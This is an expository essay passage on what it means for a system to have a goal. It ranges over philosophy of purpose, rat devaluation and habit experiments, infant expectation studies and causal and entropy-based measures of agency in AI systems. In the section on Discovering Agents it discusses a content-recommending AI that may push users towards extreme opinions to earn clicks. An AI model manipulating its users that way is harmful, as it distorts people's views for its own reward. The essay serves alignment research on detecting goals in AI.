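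1. On the revised account, a cat crouching at a mousehole is trying to catch a mouse, because it would go after a mouse if one appeared.
2. It would also go after a bowl of cream if one appeared.
3. So on the revised account its crouching is directed at cream as much as at mice.
4. But the cat is not crouching there to get cream, so the account attributes too many goals.

One way to answer is to look at the cat's internal states. In 1979 the philosopher Frederick Adams proposed that a goal-directed system contains a representation of its goal, which determines what the goal is even if the system never reaches it. In a thermostat, the representation would be the position of the dial. Critics reply that a thermostat can't literally represent anything. But Okasha thinks inner representations, which need not be conscious, are the most promising basis for an objective notion of goals. In his view,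 the behavioural theories failed because none of them could at once exclude the ball in the bowl, identify a single goal and allow for goals that a system never reaches.

Someone who wants to rely only on behaviour can reply differently. The second premise describes what the cat would do if cream turned up, which is a fact about its appetites in general, but the relevant fact is what its present crouching depends on. If someone blocks the hole and gets rid of the smell of mice, the cat will probably go elsewhere, while removing the cream from the kitchen has no effect. This test favours the mouse over the cream as the goal without mentioning intentions, but it does not distinguish mice from voles or anything else small that moves, and it assumes that the cat notices the change.

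### Purposes as powers and purposes as fields

Tugby argues that the reply about what would happen runs into problems known from the debate over dispositions such as fragility and solubility. On the simple theory, a wire is live if current would flow when a conductor touched it. C. B. Martin's counterexample is an "electro-fink", a device that cuts the power at the instant of contact. The wire is live until a conductor touches it, but no current would flow. In Tugby's parallel case, the cat's owner would offer it salmon the moment a mouse appeared. The cat would then ignore the mouse, although until that moment it was waiting for one.

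David Lewis tried to repair the theory of dispositions by requiring the object to keep the internal property responsible for the disposition. The same repair would handle the salmon case by requiring the cat's psychological state to stay the same. But it doesn't cover outside interference that leaves the internal property unchanged. A pile of uranium above its critical mass is disposed to undergo a chain reaction, and boron rods prevent the reaction by absorbing radiation, without changing the uranium. Tugby's equivalent is a bird of prey that keeps missing because its prey cast confusing shadows. There are also false positives, such as Lewis's styrofoam dish, which is not fragile but would break if struck because the noise would provoke someone nearby to tear it apart. Similarly, a bird that always wounds its prey without killing it looks as if wounding were its goal.

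Nobody could list every possible obstacle, so it is hard to repair the theory by saying that the system would reach its goal if there were none. If an obstacle is whatever prevents the outcome, the theory amounts only to the claim that the outcome will occur unless something stops it. Appealing to normal conditions has the same difficulty if one needs to know the goal before deciding which conditions are normal. Tugby also mentions a more promising theory by David Manley and Ryan Wasserman, on which a thing has a disposition if it would respond in a suitable proportion of the relevant cases. Applied to goals, this theory would allow some failures, but one would still have to specify which cases are relevant and what proportion is suitable.

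Tugby concludes that goal-directedness may be a real property, a "power" of certain complex systems, and that claims about what a system would do are true because of this power. A power is directed at its outcome whether or not the outcome ever occurs, so this view can explain how a system has a goal it fails to achieve. He doesn't claim to have shown that a theory based on behaviour is impossible, and he concedes that it is unclear whether powers can account for goals that are impossible to achieve.

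If Tugby is right, consistent pursuit under changed conditions is a symptom of having a goal and cannot be what having a goal consists in. The distinction matters less for finding out what a system's goal is, because anyone who wants to know whether the bird has the power to kill or only the power to wound will still have to remove the shadows and watch what it does.

In *Upper-directed systems* (2012), the biologist Daniel McShea argues that every apparently goal-directed thing gets its direction from outside. It moves within a larger structure that guides it without determining its exact path. A bacterium swims in a gradient of food, and a torpedo moves through the sound spreading from a ship. In later work with Gunnar Babcock, McShea calls these structures fields. A field explains persistence because a torpedo knocked off course by a current is still within the sound and can steer by it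 again. It also explains plasticity because a torpedo can follow the sound to the ship from any side.

On this account, the field determines which changes in its situation a system can withstand. The torpedo can start anywhere within earshot of the ship, but if the ship's engines stop, nothing directs it any more. A decoy that makes the same noise creates its own field, which leads the torpedo just as reliably to the wrong place. The ball in the bowl fits the pattern to a small degree, with gravity and the bowl guiding it.

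The main drawback is that whether a system has a goal now depends on its surroundings. If one of two identical torpedoes were near a ship and the other in a silent sea, only the first would be goal-directed, whereas Nagel and Rosenblueth took purpose to belong to the system itself. The empty mousehole is also difficult, because no mouse is there to produce a field. McShea could appeal to the smell that mice have left behind, or to the cat's hunger, since he treats wants as larger states within the animal that direct its thoughts and movements. But appealing to hunger puts the source of direction back inside the cat.

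## Telling goals from habits in animals and infants

Since around 1980, psychologists have tested whether an animal's action is goal-directed by changing what the animal wants, such as by changing its hunger, while leaving its surroundings alone. They call an action goal-directed if the animal does it because it knows the action produces a certain outcome and currently wants that outcome. Such an action should become rarer as soon as the outcome loses its appeal. A habit is an action that familiar surroundings trigger automatically, so it should continue whether or not the animal still wants what the action used to bring.

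### Spoiling the food

A rat that presses a lever for food may be pursuing the food or acting out of habit, and the pressing can look the same either way. To tell the two apart, Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and also gave them a second kind regardless of what they did. They then gave one group an aversion to the food it had worked for and the other an aversion to the free food. Researchers usually create such an aversion by injecting lithium chloride to make the rat ill after it has eaten. When the rats returned to the lever, which no longer delivered anything, those with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed less than the others.

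Both groups had the same training and each had an aversion to a familiar food, which later tests confirmed was about equally strong in both groups, so neither illness nor a general loss of appetite explains the difference. The rats must have learned during training that the lever produced that particular food, and they used this knowledge once the food had changed, although pressing the lever had never given them spoiled food.

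This conclusion depends on testing without food. If each press had still delivered a disgusting pellet, even a purely habitual rat would have learned to stop. Without pellets, the rats can still learn that the lever no longer works, but both groups have the same chance to learn this.

Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, ran both kinds of test. Their sixteen thirsty rats had to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sugar water. Half of the rats received lithium chloride right after the sugar water, which gave them an aversion to it. The other half received the lithium chloride six hours later and developed no aversion. In a test without sugar water, the rats with the aversion performed the second action less often than the other group, but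 the first action just as often. Once the sugar water was available again, they soon performed both actions less.

In a second experiment, rats that tasted the sugar water again before the test performed the first action less, so that action had not become a habit. It seems that a rat has to taste the food and find that it now dislikes it before it cuts back on actions that come well before the reward. A rat that keeps pressing may therefore be pursuing a food it wrongly expects to enjoy, much as the uninformed minimax player pursues a win under rules that no longer apply. The drop in the second action is ambiguous too. Balleine and colleagues attribute it to a Pavlovian process in which cues near the food lose their attraction, which does not require the rat to know what its action brings about.

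### Overtraining

In 1982, Adams reported that the effect of spoiling rats' food pellets depends on how long the rats have trained. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed the lever less once the pellets were spoiled, while rats that had earned 500 pressed about as much as rats whose pellets were still good. The standard interpretation is that repetition turns a goal-directed action into a habit, though the two look the same until the food changes.

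Other researchers have found the first half of this result in mice. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026) reports that briefly trained mice pressed less for a flavoured drink after 45 minutes of free access to it than after free access to another flavour. The effect of long training is less consistent. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* (2019), a review, notes that in many studies actions remained sensitive to the value of the outcome even after extensive training. This seems common when animals can choose between two actions with different rewards.

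The rate of reward may also affect whether behavior becomes habitual. In *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices* (2025), rats trained extensively on two levers. Rats whose levers each delivered food about once every 90 seconds still responded to devaluation, but rats whose levers each delivered it about every 15 seconds did not. The second group had also earned much more food in total, so this comparison alone cannot show that the rate caused the difference.

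### Changes to the route and changes to the worth

These experiments seem to conflict with defining goals by consistent pursuit. A rat that keeps pressing when its situation changes counts as habitual, while one that gives up counts as goal-directed. Romeo, by contrast, showed he had a goal by not giving up when he met a wall.

The conflict disappears if we distinguish two kinds of change. A wall changes the route to an outcome, and an animal that wants the outcome should find another way to reach it. Spoiling the food changes how much the outcome is worth to the animal, and an animal that was acting because it valued the food should stop. In both cases, a goal-directed animal adjusts its actions to their expected results, while an animal acting from habit does not.

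Psychologists have a second test, contingency degradation, which changes the route. After rats have learned that pressing a lever brings one food and pulling a chain brings another, the experimenter starts to deliver one of the foods for free. The rats still like it, but they no longer need to work for it, and goal-directed rats reduce the action that used to earn it. The standard measure is

ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action).

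If pressing brings food 60 per cent of the time and food never comes without pressing, ΔP is 0.6. If food also comes 90 per cent of the time without pressing, ΔP falls to −0.3, and the animal does better by waiting. Unlike with devaluation, the animal can discover this change only by experiencing the new arrangement. Even a habit may therefore fade eventually, so what matters is how quickly behaviour adjusts.

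The two tests together can tell apart three rats that would press equally often in training.

| What explains the pressing | Pellets now come more often without pressing | Pellets are now disgusting |
|---|---|---|
| The rat wants food it likes | stops | stops |
| The rat wants pellets, whatever they taste like | stops | keeps pressing |
| The rat has a habit of pressing | keeps pressing, at least for a while | keeps pressing |

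The rat in the middle row is a problem for devaluation studies. It pursues one outcome consistently, but it counts as habitual in a devaluation test because the test is based on the assumption that the rat's goal is food it likes. That assumption is reasonable for rats but less safe for people, who may want to collect something they have no wish to eat.

The tests can also disagree because the label "goal-directed" covers two abilities that are at least partly separate. One is noticing that an action no longer affects the outcome, and the other is acting on a change in what one wants. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which damage to hippocampal structures made rats insensitive to contingency degradation, which tests the first ability, but left them sensitive to devaluation, which tests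 the second.

### Stored values and predicted consequences

Reinforcement learning has a computational version of the distinction between habits and goals. A model-free learner stores a value for each action and adjusts it after each result, without representing why the action was good. A model-based learner learns what each action leads to and calculates the action's value from the current value of its predicted consequences.

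*Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* simulates devaluation by treating the food as worth 1 before the poisoning and −1 afterwards. A simple example with these values shows why psychologists test without food. Suppose a model-free learner moves its stored value of pressing a tenth of the way towards the result after each press. After 100 rewarded presses, the stored value is almost exactly 1. Spoiling the food away from the lever does not change it, because no press has yet had a bad result. Ten unrewarded presses reduce it to about 0.35, and further ones never take it below zero. If the presses delivered spoiled pellets instead, the value would be negative after seven presses and the learner would stop. A model-based learner that knows the pellets are bad calculates, before its first press, that pressing is worth −1.

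Dual-system theories hold that animals learn in both ways at once, and that practice shifts control towards the stored values. The best-known attempt to measure both in people is the two-step task, which the neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011. A person first chooses between options A and B. Option A leads to room 1 on 70 per cent of trials and to room 2 on 30 per cent, and option B does the reverse. In each room, the person makes another choice, which may win money, and the chances of winning drift over time.

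Suppose that choosing A rarely leads to room 2 and choosing B often does. Someone chooses A, ends up in room 2 and wins. A model-free learner becomes more likely to choose A again, because A was followed by a win. A model-based learner becomes more likely to choose B, because room 2 now looks better and B is the more reliable way to get there. Daw and colleagues found that people's choices showed both patterns. According to *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018), people whose choices are more model-based also adjust better when researchers devalue an outcome. The model-free measure does not predict failure to adjust, so the evidence that it measures habits is much weaker.

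It is also doubtful that having a goal requires a model. *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, compares Shah's minimax and lookup-table players to model-based and model-free learners. Shah replied that powerful model-free systems such as OpenAI Five seem fairly goal-directed too. The comments on the post also describe a program that solves simple mazes by always following the right-hand wall. It gets out of any maze of that type without a map or predictions, so it passes the test of consistent pursuit when the maze changes.

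### The search for habits in people

Tricomi and colleagues reported producing the overtraining effect in people in 2009. They trained 31 volunteers to press keys for two snacks and then let them eat one of the snacks until they were sick of it. Volunteers with one day of training then pressed less for that snack, but those with three days kept pressing.

De Wit and colleagues tried five times to get such a result and failed each time. In one experiment, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to either wrist. Some practised twice with each warning signal and others 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist. Responses to the signal for that wrist fell by an average of 74 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for the other wrist, and extra practice made no reliable difference. In another experiment, modelled on the 2009 study, the three-day group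 pressed about 11,400 times in training and the one-day group about 2,100 times, but both groups cut back to a similar extent on the snack they no longer wanted. Molinero and colleagues also failed, using contingency degradation. In the first of their three experiments, 50 people responded at about 90 per cent of opportunities in training and at fewer than 40 per cent once waiting was better rewarded, whether they had trained with a signal for 6 blocks or 24.

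One explanation is that people form habits but can override them when they have time to think. In support, *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which the same people responded habitually when forced to act very quickly but followed their goals when they had longer to prepare. If so, the result of the test would depend on how much time people have to respond as well as on what has changed.

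Pool and colleagues, and later Gera and colleagues, also failed to find an effect of overtraining. Most of their participants in both groups hardly adjusted their pressing after eating their fill of a snack, so they suggested another explanation, that habits had already formed after a single day. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suspected that many of these participants still wanted the snack, or wanted to take some home. They replaced the snacks with pictures of diamonds and gold bars worth money, and after training told participants that one of the two would now cost them money.

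Of the 107 participants, 71 adjusted strongly. The 36 who adjusted less were 24 of the 55 people with brief training and 12 of the 52 with long training, whereas a theory of habit predicts that long training makes people adjust less. These 36 also rated the devalued picture as more pleasant than the others did, which suggests that some had misunderstood the instructions or missed the change. The correlation between how well the devaluation had worked and how much people adjusted was modest, at 0.32, so some people may still have acted from habit. But it shows that experimenters need to check that an outcome has lost its value for each person before they call that person's behaviour a habit.

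As de Wit and colleagues point out, someone who keeps pressing after devaluation might have a strong habit or weak goal-directed control. For example, patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder often keep responding after devaluation. These findings fit impaired control as well as they fit excessive habits, though they are often taken as evidence of the latter.

### What infants expect of others

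Developmental psychologists have studied the same distinction by testing what infants take someone else's goal to be. Infants can't answer questions, so researchers show them the same kind of event until it is familiar, then change the situation and measure how long they look at each of two possible outcomes. Infants tend to look longer at the outcome they did not expect.

*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known experiment, by the psychologist Amanda Woodward (1998). Infants aged five and nine months repeatedly saw a hand reach to the left for a ball and ignore a bear on the right. Woodward then swapped the toys. If the infants had learned that the hand goes to the left, a reach to the right for the ball should have surprised them. Instead, they looked longer when the hand went left and took the bear, although this movement was more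 like the earlier ones. They seem to have expected the hand to pursue the toy rather than the place. When a game-playing agent always finds its reward in one spot during training, it could likewise have learned to pursue either the reward or the spot.

In a 1995 study by György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and colleagues, twelve-month-olds watched a small circle jump over an obstacle to reach a large circle. Once the obstacle no longer blocked the way, the infants looked longer if the small circle still jumped than if it went straight across. *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, by Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, explains that a second group had seen the same jump from the start with no obstacle in the way, and these infants looked equally long at both. A general preference for watching jumps therefore doesn't explain the first group's reaction. Those infants had apparently worked out that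 the small circle wanted to reach the large one by a short path, an explanation that didn't fit the jump the second group had seen.

Baker and colleagues turn this reasoning into a formula. An observer starts with a prior probability for each candidate goal g and updates it on how well g predicts the behaviour seen in each environment:

P(g | behaviour) ∝ P(g) × P(behaviour 1 | g, environment 1) × P(behaviour 2 | g, environment 2) × …

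Sixteen adults watched a cartoon mouse run to cheese from four starting points. In one condition, the mouse always took a fairly direct path. In the other, it went through the same unmarked spot in the middle every time, even when this was a detour. The first run was identical in both conditions and passed through the spot.

To see how the formula works, suppose an observer initially thinks "get the cheese" is 20 times as likely as "get the cheese by way of the spot". The first run leaves the odds at 20 to 1, because both goals predict it. If each detour is five times as probable under the second goal, the odds fall to 4 to 1 after the second run, 0.8 to 1 after the third, and 0.16 to 1 after the fourth. Participants also changed their ratings gradually, becoming more confident with each detour that the mouse would take another.

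Gandhi and colleagues built the Baby Intuitions Benchmark to test infants and machines on such questions in the same way, using short animations of simple shapes moving around a grid. In *Commonsense Psychology in Human Infants and Machines*, Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) showed these animations to eleven-month-olds. In the task based on Woodward's experiment, the infants looked longer when the shape went to a new object in the old place. The result was barely significant (p = 0.049), though a smaller experiment had given a similar one. The infants also looked longer when a shape that had gone around an obstacle kept taking the long way after the obstacle had gone or moved (p = 0.008).

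In three other tasks, the infants did not show the expectation being tested. For example, they did not look longer when a shape abandoned a preferred object it could still reach than when barriers had sealed the object off. Stojnić and colleagues suggest that new barriers may have made the grid look like a different place, so the infants did not expect the shape to have the same goal there. If so, infants expect a goal to persist through some changes of situation but have no definite expectation about others.

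The three neural networks in the study had trained on thousands of similar animations. They predicted the movements in held-out training examples well, but their predictions in the test did not resemble the infants' expectations. One network predicted that the shape would return to the old place, and the other two made no clear prediction about place or object. All three predicted that a previously efficient shape would stay efficient, even more strongly than the infants did. These were small networks that learned only from the animations, so the comparison is weak evidence about today's much larger models. It still shows that an observer can predict an agent's movements accurately on familiar examples without having learned the agent's goal.

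### The digger wasp

The digger wasp seems to repeat a movement it no longer needs, as did the behaviour that surprised Gergely and Csibra's infants. The female paralyses a cricket to feed her young, drags it to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes in to inspect, and comes out to pull the cricket inside. In the nineteenth century, the French entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a short distance away while a wasp was inside. She came out, dragged the cricket back to the entrance and went in to inspect again. Fabre did this about forty times, and she repeated the inspection every time. Writers on the mind, Dennett among them, have often used the wasp as an example of behaviour that looks intelligent until someone disturbs it. Douglas Hofstadter coined "sphexish" for such behaviour, after the wasp's genus, *Sphex*.

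The philosopher Fred Keijzer traced the history of the wasp story in 2013 and found that its tellers usually leave out what happened when Fabre repeated the experiment with another colony. Those wasps stopped inspecting after two or three displacements and dragged the cricket straight in. Later observers also found that wasps vary. Keijzer argues that the simplified version survived because it contrasts conveniently with flexible human thought.

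Even the first wasp is a doubtful example of an animal without a goal. She recovered the cricket after each of the forty disturbances, so she kept pursuing the outcome of getting it to the burrow. Only her inspection was inflexible, and it made her do only slightly worse than the best possible wasp. Whether she passes the test depends on how much regret it tolerates. Another of Fabre's experiments is harder to reconcile with wasps having a goal of feeding their young. He took the prey out of a burrow that a wasp was about to close, and she went in, came out again and sealed the empty burrow.

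## Goals defined by response to interventions

When psychologists spoil a rat's food, or start giving it for free, they change one thing and keep the rest of the experiment the same. Causal models describe such changes exactly. A causal model has a variable for each relevant feature of a situation, an arrow from each variable to the ones it directly affects, and a rule for how each variable depends on the variables with arrows into it. If a mouse finds cheese by smell, one arrow runs from the cheese's position to the smell and another from the smell to the mouse's movement. An intervention replaces one of the rules and leaves the others as they were. Moving the cheese moves the smell too, but spraying cheese scent at the other end of the corridor doesn't move the cheese.

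A distribution shift is then an intervention, or several at once. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that answers questions about weather reports. In training, the reported temperatures have a mean of 10 °C and a standard deviation of 5 °C. Sending the system reports from a hotter country is an intervention that changes the mean to 20 °C and the standard deviation to 4 °C.

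*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) points out that different interventions can produce the same new distribution. Suppose the cheese used to be on the right half the time and is now there three quarters of the time. Someone may be moving half of the left-hand cheeses to the right, or placing every cheese at random with a three-quarters chance of the right. In a corridor where the cheese started on the right 90 per cent of the time, the first intervention would raise the figure to 95 per cent and the second would lower it to 75. The new frequencies alone don't show which intervention took place.

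### Agents as systems that would adapt

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent roughly as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets prices to maximize profit would change them if it learned that its customers cared more about price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

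In their main example, a mouse starts on the middle of three squares and steps left or right. The floor is icy, so with probability p = 0.75 the mouse ends up on the side it chose, and otherwise it slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. Stepping right gets the mouse the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and stepping left with probability 0.3. If q drops to 0.1, left becomes the better step. Left is also better if q stays at 0.9 and p drops to 0.25, because a mouse that steps left will then usually slip to the right.

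The model has three ordinary variables: the mouse's step D, its resulting position X, and U, which is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 otherwise. The arrows run from D to X to U. Each variable also has a mechanism, which governs how it depends on its causes. The mechanism of X is the slipperiness p, the mechanism of U is the cheese's distribution q, and the mechanism of D is the mouse's decision rule. Most causal models assume that mechanisms don't affect one another, but Kenton and colleagues drop this assumption because an agent is something whose decision rule depends on how the rest of the world works.

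To intervene on a mechanism, an experimenter changes it for many rounds in a row, until the mouse settles into new behaviour. (Strictly, this takes infinitely many rounds.) Pushing the mouse to the left in a single round is an intervention on a variable, which gives the mouse no chance to adjust its rule. The procedure for finding agents has four steps.

1. Hold everything else fixed, change one variable or mechanism, and draw an arrow from it to whatever responds. The mouse's decision rule responds to both p and q.
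2. Look for responses that are only a means to something else. Make the cheese independent of the mouse's position, for example by handing it out on a coin toss. The mouse no longer has any reason to adapt to the ice, so it cared about its position only for the sake of the cheese. Nothing in the model lies beyond getting the cheese, so the response to q passes this check.
3. Look for responses that serve no purpose. Make the mouse's position independent of its step, and see whether its rule still responds to q. A mouse that wants cheese has no reason to respond any more. A mouse that some reflex pulls towards the usual side of the cheese would go on turning.
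4. Label a variable a decision if its mechanism still receives an arrow after these checks, and a utility if its mechanism still sends one.

In the icy mouse example, this procedure classifies D as a decision, U as a utility and X as neither. It also distinguishes between the three kinds of mouse in the corridor example, which all step right at first.

| What the mouse is doing | Ice now reverses most steps | Cheese now mostly on the left | Ice now reverses most steps, and position no longer affects the cheese | Variable labelled a utility |
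|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting the cheese | steps left | steps left | no change | getting the cheese |
| Going to the right-hand square | steps left | no change | steps left | position |
| Repeating a step to the right | no change | no change | no change | none, so no agent |

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers the true structure under five assumptions. The most demanding is that every agent responds optimally, with zero regret, to every intervention on a mechanism. Another is that an agent always breaks ties in the same way, since a mouse that switched sides arbitrarily would seem to be responding to the intervention. The assumptions also exclude some ordinary cases, such as a person and a robot that share one utility function, where the procedure attributes all their decisions to a single agent.

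The definition is useful for checking claims about what an AI system is trying to influence. Some researchers worried that a system recommending content might push its users towards extreme opinions, because extreme users are easier to predict and so yield more clicks. An earlier proposal was to reward the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so that it would gain nothing by changing those opinions. But Kenton and colleagues note that engineers usually build such a model from past clicks, which reflect how recommendations changed people. If people reacted to content differently, the model would differ, and so would the policy trained on it. By their test, the system may therefore still be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way.

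### Who does the adapting

The thermostat does not adapt when someone wires it to an air conditioner, so it isn't an agent by this definition. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the air conditioner, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. They treat reinforcement learning similarly. The training process is an agent because it would produce a different policy in a different environment, but the trained policy generally isn't, because nothing adjusts it after training.

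A system's response to an intervention can depend on whether it is retrained afterward, which seriously limits this definition for predicting what a finished system will do. Suppose training has taught a program to go to the corner of a maze where the cheese always was. If engineers moved the cheese and retrained the program, it would learn to go to the new place, so the program and its training together pursue the cheese. Without retraining, the finished program may still go to the corner. But a finished program can also adapt without retraining if its input tells it what has changed. Kenton and colleagues classify people as agents partly because one can simply explain the change to them, and the same might hold for a program that understands language.

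Ryan Carey, commenting on *Discovering Agents* (2022), zac_kenton's AI Alignment Forum summary of the paper, objects that applying the definition to a physical system requires knowing which parts of it count as a policy. He asks whether a spinal reflex is one, and how accurate an ant's picture of a coming battle must be before its decision to fight counts as a response to the world. He doubts these questions have right answers, and thinks the definition mainly shows how hard it is to identify agents. Tom Everitt, a co-author of the paper, replies that a reflex would be different if humans had evolved in another world, so it inherits its agency from evolution, as the thermostat does from its designers. He suggests reserving "proper agents" for systems that can adapt by themselves, as humans can without evolving again.

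On Everitt's view, the headless frog that wipes acid off its knee with the other foot would get at least part of its purpose from evolution. Whether it is also a proper agent depends on whether its spinal cord could learn a new response if wiping began to make the irritation worse. Physiologists could test this, so at least some cases can be settled despite Carey's doubts. But the definition does not specify how much of a system's history to include, and the answer depends on that choice.

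### What a goal predicts at each level of competence

MacDermott and Everitt, who both worked on *Discovering Agents*, later helped develop a measure of goal-directedness that doesn't use mechanism variables. They avoided these variables because the same mouse can be diagrammed with or without them, and Kenton and colleagues' procedure identifies an agent only in the diagram that includes them. They also wanted to measure goal-directedness by degree instead of with a yes or no. MacDermott and colleagues call the measure maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), and it builds on Dennett's intentional stance.

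A goal alone predicts very little about behaviour, because a clumsy mouse and a skilful one that both want cheese behave differently. MacDermott and colleagues therefore work out what the goal predicts at each level of competence. For each expected utility that some policy could achieve, they choose the most random policy that achieves it, using entropy to measure randomness. They choose the most random one so as to assume nothing about the mouse except its goal and how well it does.

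Suppose the mouse sees cheese on its left or right with equal probability and gets it 80 per cent of the time. It might go towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time on both sides. It might instead always go right when the cheese is on the right, and go left 60 per cent of the time when the cheese is on the left, which gives the same average. Wanting cheese doesn't explain the second policy's bias to the right, and that policy is less random than the first, so it isn't the one we would predict from the goal.

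For a single decision, the predicted policies all have the form

P(action) ∝ exp(β × expected utility of the action),

where β expresses competence. At β = 0 the mouse moves at random, and as β grows it almost always takes the best action. With a utility of 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, going towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time corresponds to β = log 2, or about 0.69.

The score is the predictive gain over chance, using whichever level of competence predicts best:

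MEG(π) = max over π′ of E_π [ Σ ( log π′(action | observation) − log(1/n) ) ].

Here π is the system's actual policy, π′ ranges over the policies that the goal predicts, n is the number of available actions, and the sum runs over all the system's decisions. For the mouse that goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best prediction is 80 per cent, which has an average log-probability of 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. A coin flip has log 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. Predicting 90 per cent would give a score of only 0.15. For a mouse that always goes towards the cheese, the best prediction is 100 per cent, which has a log-probability of 0, so the score is 0.69.

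MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a simulated 4-by-10 grid with a goal in one corner and a cliff along the way. Scores fell towards zero as they replaced more of the best policy's moves with random ones. They then enlarged the goal region from one square to four and measured an optimal policy for each size. The score for the actual goal fell from 37.8 with one square to 16.8 with three, and was 18.9 with four. Reaching an easy goal is weak evidence that a policy is trying to reach it, because many policies would.

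They also searched for the utility function that best predicted the behaviour, and its score stayed between about 32 and 35 throughout. The policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal containing only those squares also fitted its behaviour, and that goal was harder to reach by accident. Blocking the nearest squares would distinguish the two goals, because a policy pursuing any of the four goal squares would go to another one.

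### One policy, several scores

A mouse that always goes right scores 0.69 or 0, depending on whether the cheese is always on the right or there only half the time. The scores in between follow from the formula, because the mouse goes towards the cheese exactly as often as the cheese is on the right. If that happens with probability q, its score is

log 2 + q log q + (1 − q) log(1 − q).

The table applies the formula to several values of q, and gives the scores of two mice that respond to the cheese for comparison.

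| How often the cheese is on the right | Always goes right | Goes towards the cheese 80% of the time | Always goes towards the cheese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| Half the time | 0 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| Never | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.69 |

The mouse in the second column follows the same policy in every row, which is to go right. When the cheese is on the right 80 per cent of the time, this mouse scores the same as one that goes for the cheese but makes mistakes. Someone could tell them apart by checking where the cheese was each time a mouse missed it, because the mouse that always goes right misses only when the cheese is on the left.

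In the last row, the cheese is never on the right, so the mouse never gets it, and its score returns to the maximum. MEG counts reliably avoiding something as being as goal-directed as reliably getting it, since both are unlikely to happen by accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention that the score could be made negative for any policy that does worse than chance, which would make this one −0.69.

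### True goals and spurious ones

MacDermott and colleagues point out that two policies that differ only in their first move can receive very different scores, because that move may lead them to different parts of the world. They suggest returning to interventions, as Kenton and colleagues do, to distinguish "true" goals from spurious ones. A true goal would predict behaviour well across distribution shifts, while a spurious goal predicts it well on one distribution, perhaps only because it is correlated with the true goal there.

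Interventions would also help separate ends from means. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect a target only through an intermediate variable, its MEG score for the intermediate variable is at least as high as its score for the target. On the icy floor, the mouse affects whether it gets the cheese only through its position, so it scores at least as high for position as for cheese. Kenton and colleagues' second step separates the two goals by breaking the link between position and cheese and checking whether the mouse still responds to the ice.

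MacDermott and colleagues left a version of MEG for interventions to future work, and no published paper appears to have developed one since. Computing MEG separately in each changed situation and calling a goal true if the score stays high can give the wrong answer. The mouse that always goes right would pass a test with cheese always on the right and then always on the left. It scores 0.69 both times, because the best-fitting β makes it a perfect cheese-seeker in the first situation and a perfect cheese-avoider in the second. Requiring a single β for the whole family of shifts solves the problem. If the two situations have equal weight, the calculation is the same as for the coin flip, and the mouse scores 0. With weights of 80 and 20 per cent, it would score 0.19. Such a measure therefore depends on how much weight each shift gets, as well as on which shifts it includes.

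In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) compare how likely a policy is to result from optimizing a randomly chosen reward function with how likely it is to result from picking a policy at random. A variant places rewards on only a few states, which favours policies that look far ahead. They expect goal-directed policies to generalize, but their measure compares policies within a given environment. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt et al., 2025) measures goal-directedness relative to ability, with a score of 1 when a system makes full use of its abilities on a task and 0 when it performs at random. A system that measures blocks badly can still score 1 for building the best tower it can. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* scores how far an agent's individual moves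 depart from the best ones.

*Introducing Project Telos* describes a research project, led by Mario Giulianelli of University College London, that comes closest in practice to what MacDermott and colleagues suggested. The researchers tell a language model to reach a particular square on a grid. They then plan to rotate or reflect the grid, add walls, move the goal square or the agent partway through, and finally introduce competing goals. The evidence that an agent has a goal grows with each change it adapts to, but the researchers don't combine the results into a single score.

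The project's first results show why it is hard to decide how close to the best policy an agent must be to count as goal-directed. The researchers asked the model gpt-oss-20B for its move at every square of 9 by 9 grids. At some squares the model chose to walk into a wall. On some grids, its moves at two neighbouring squares each led to the other, so an agent that entered either would go back and forth forever. An agent could therefore have the right move at most squares and still never reach the goal. The researchers do not yet have an answer.

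### The agent as a policy oracle

Friedl and colleagues avoid this difficulty by defining an agent as an idealized "policy oracle", a function that gives a policy for every possible intervention on a causal model. Given p and q, for example, the cheese-seeking mouse on the ice steps right if both are above one half or both are below it, and left if only one is above. Richens and Everitt used the same construction to prove that an agent that performs well enough under enough interventions must have learned a causal model of its environment.

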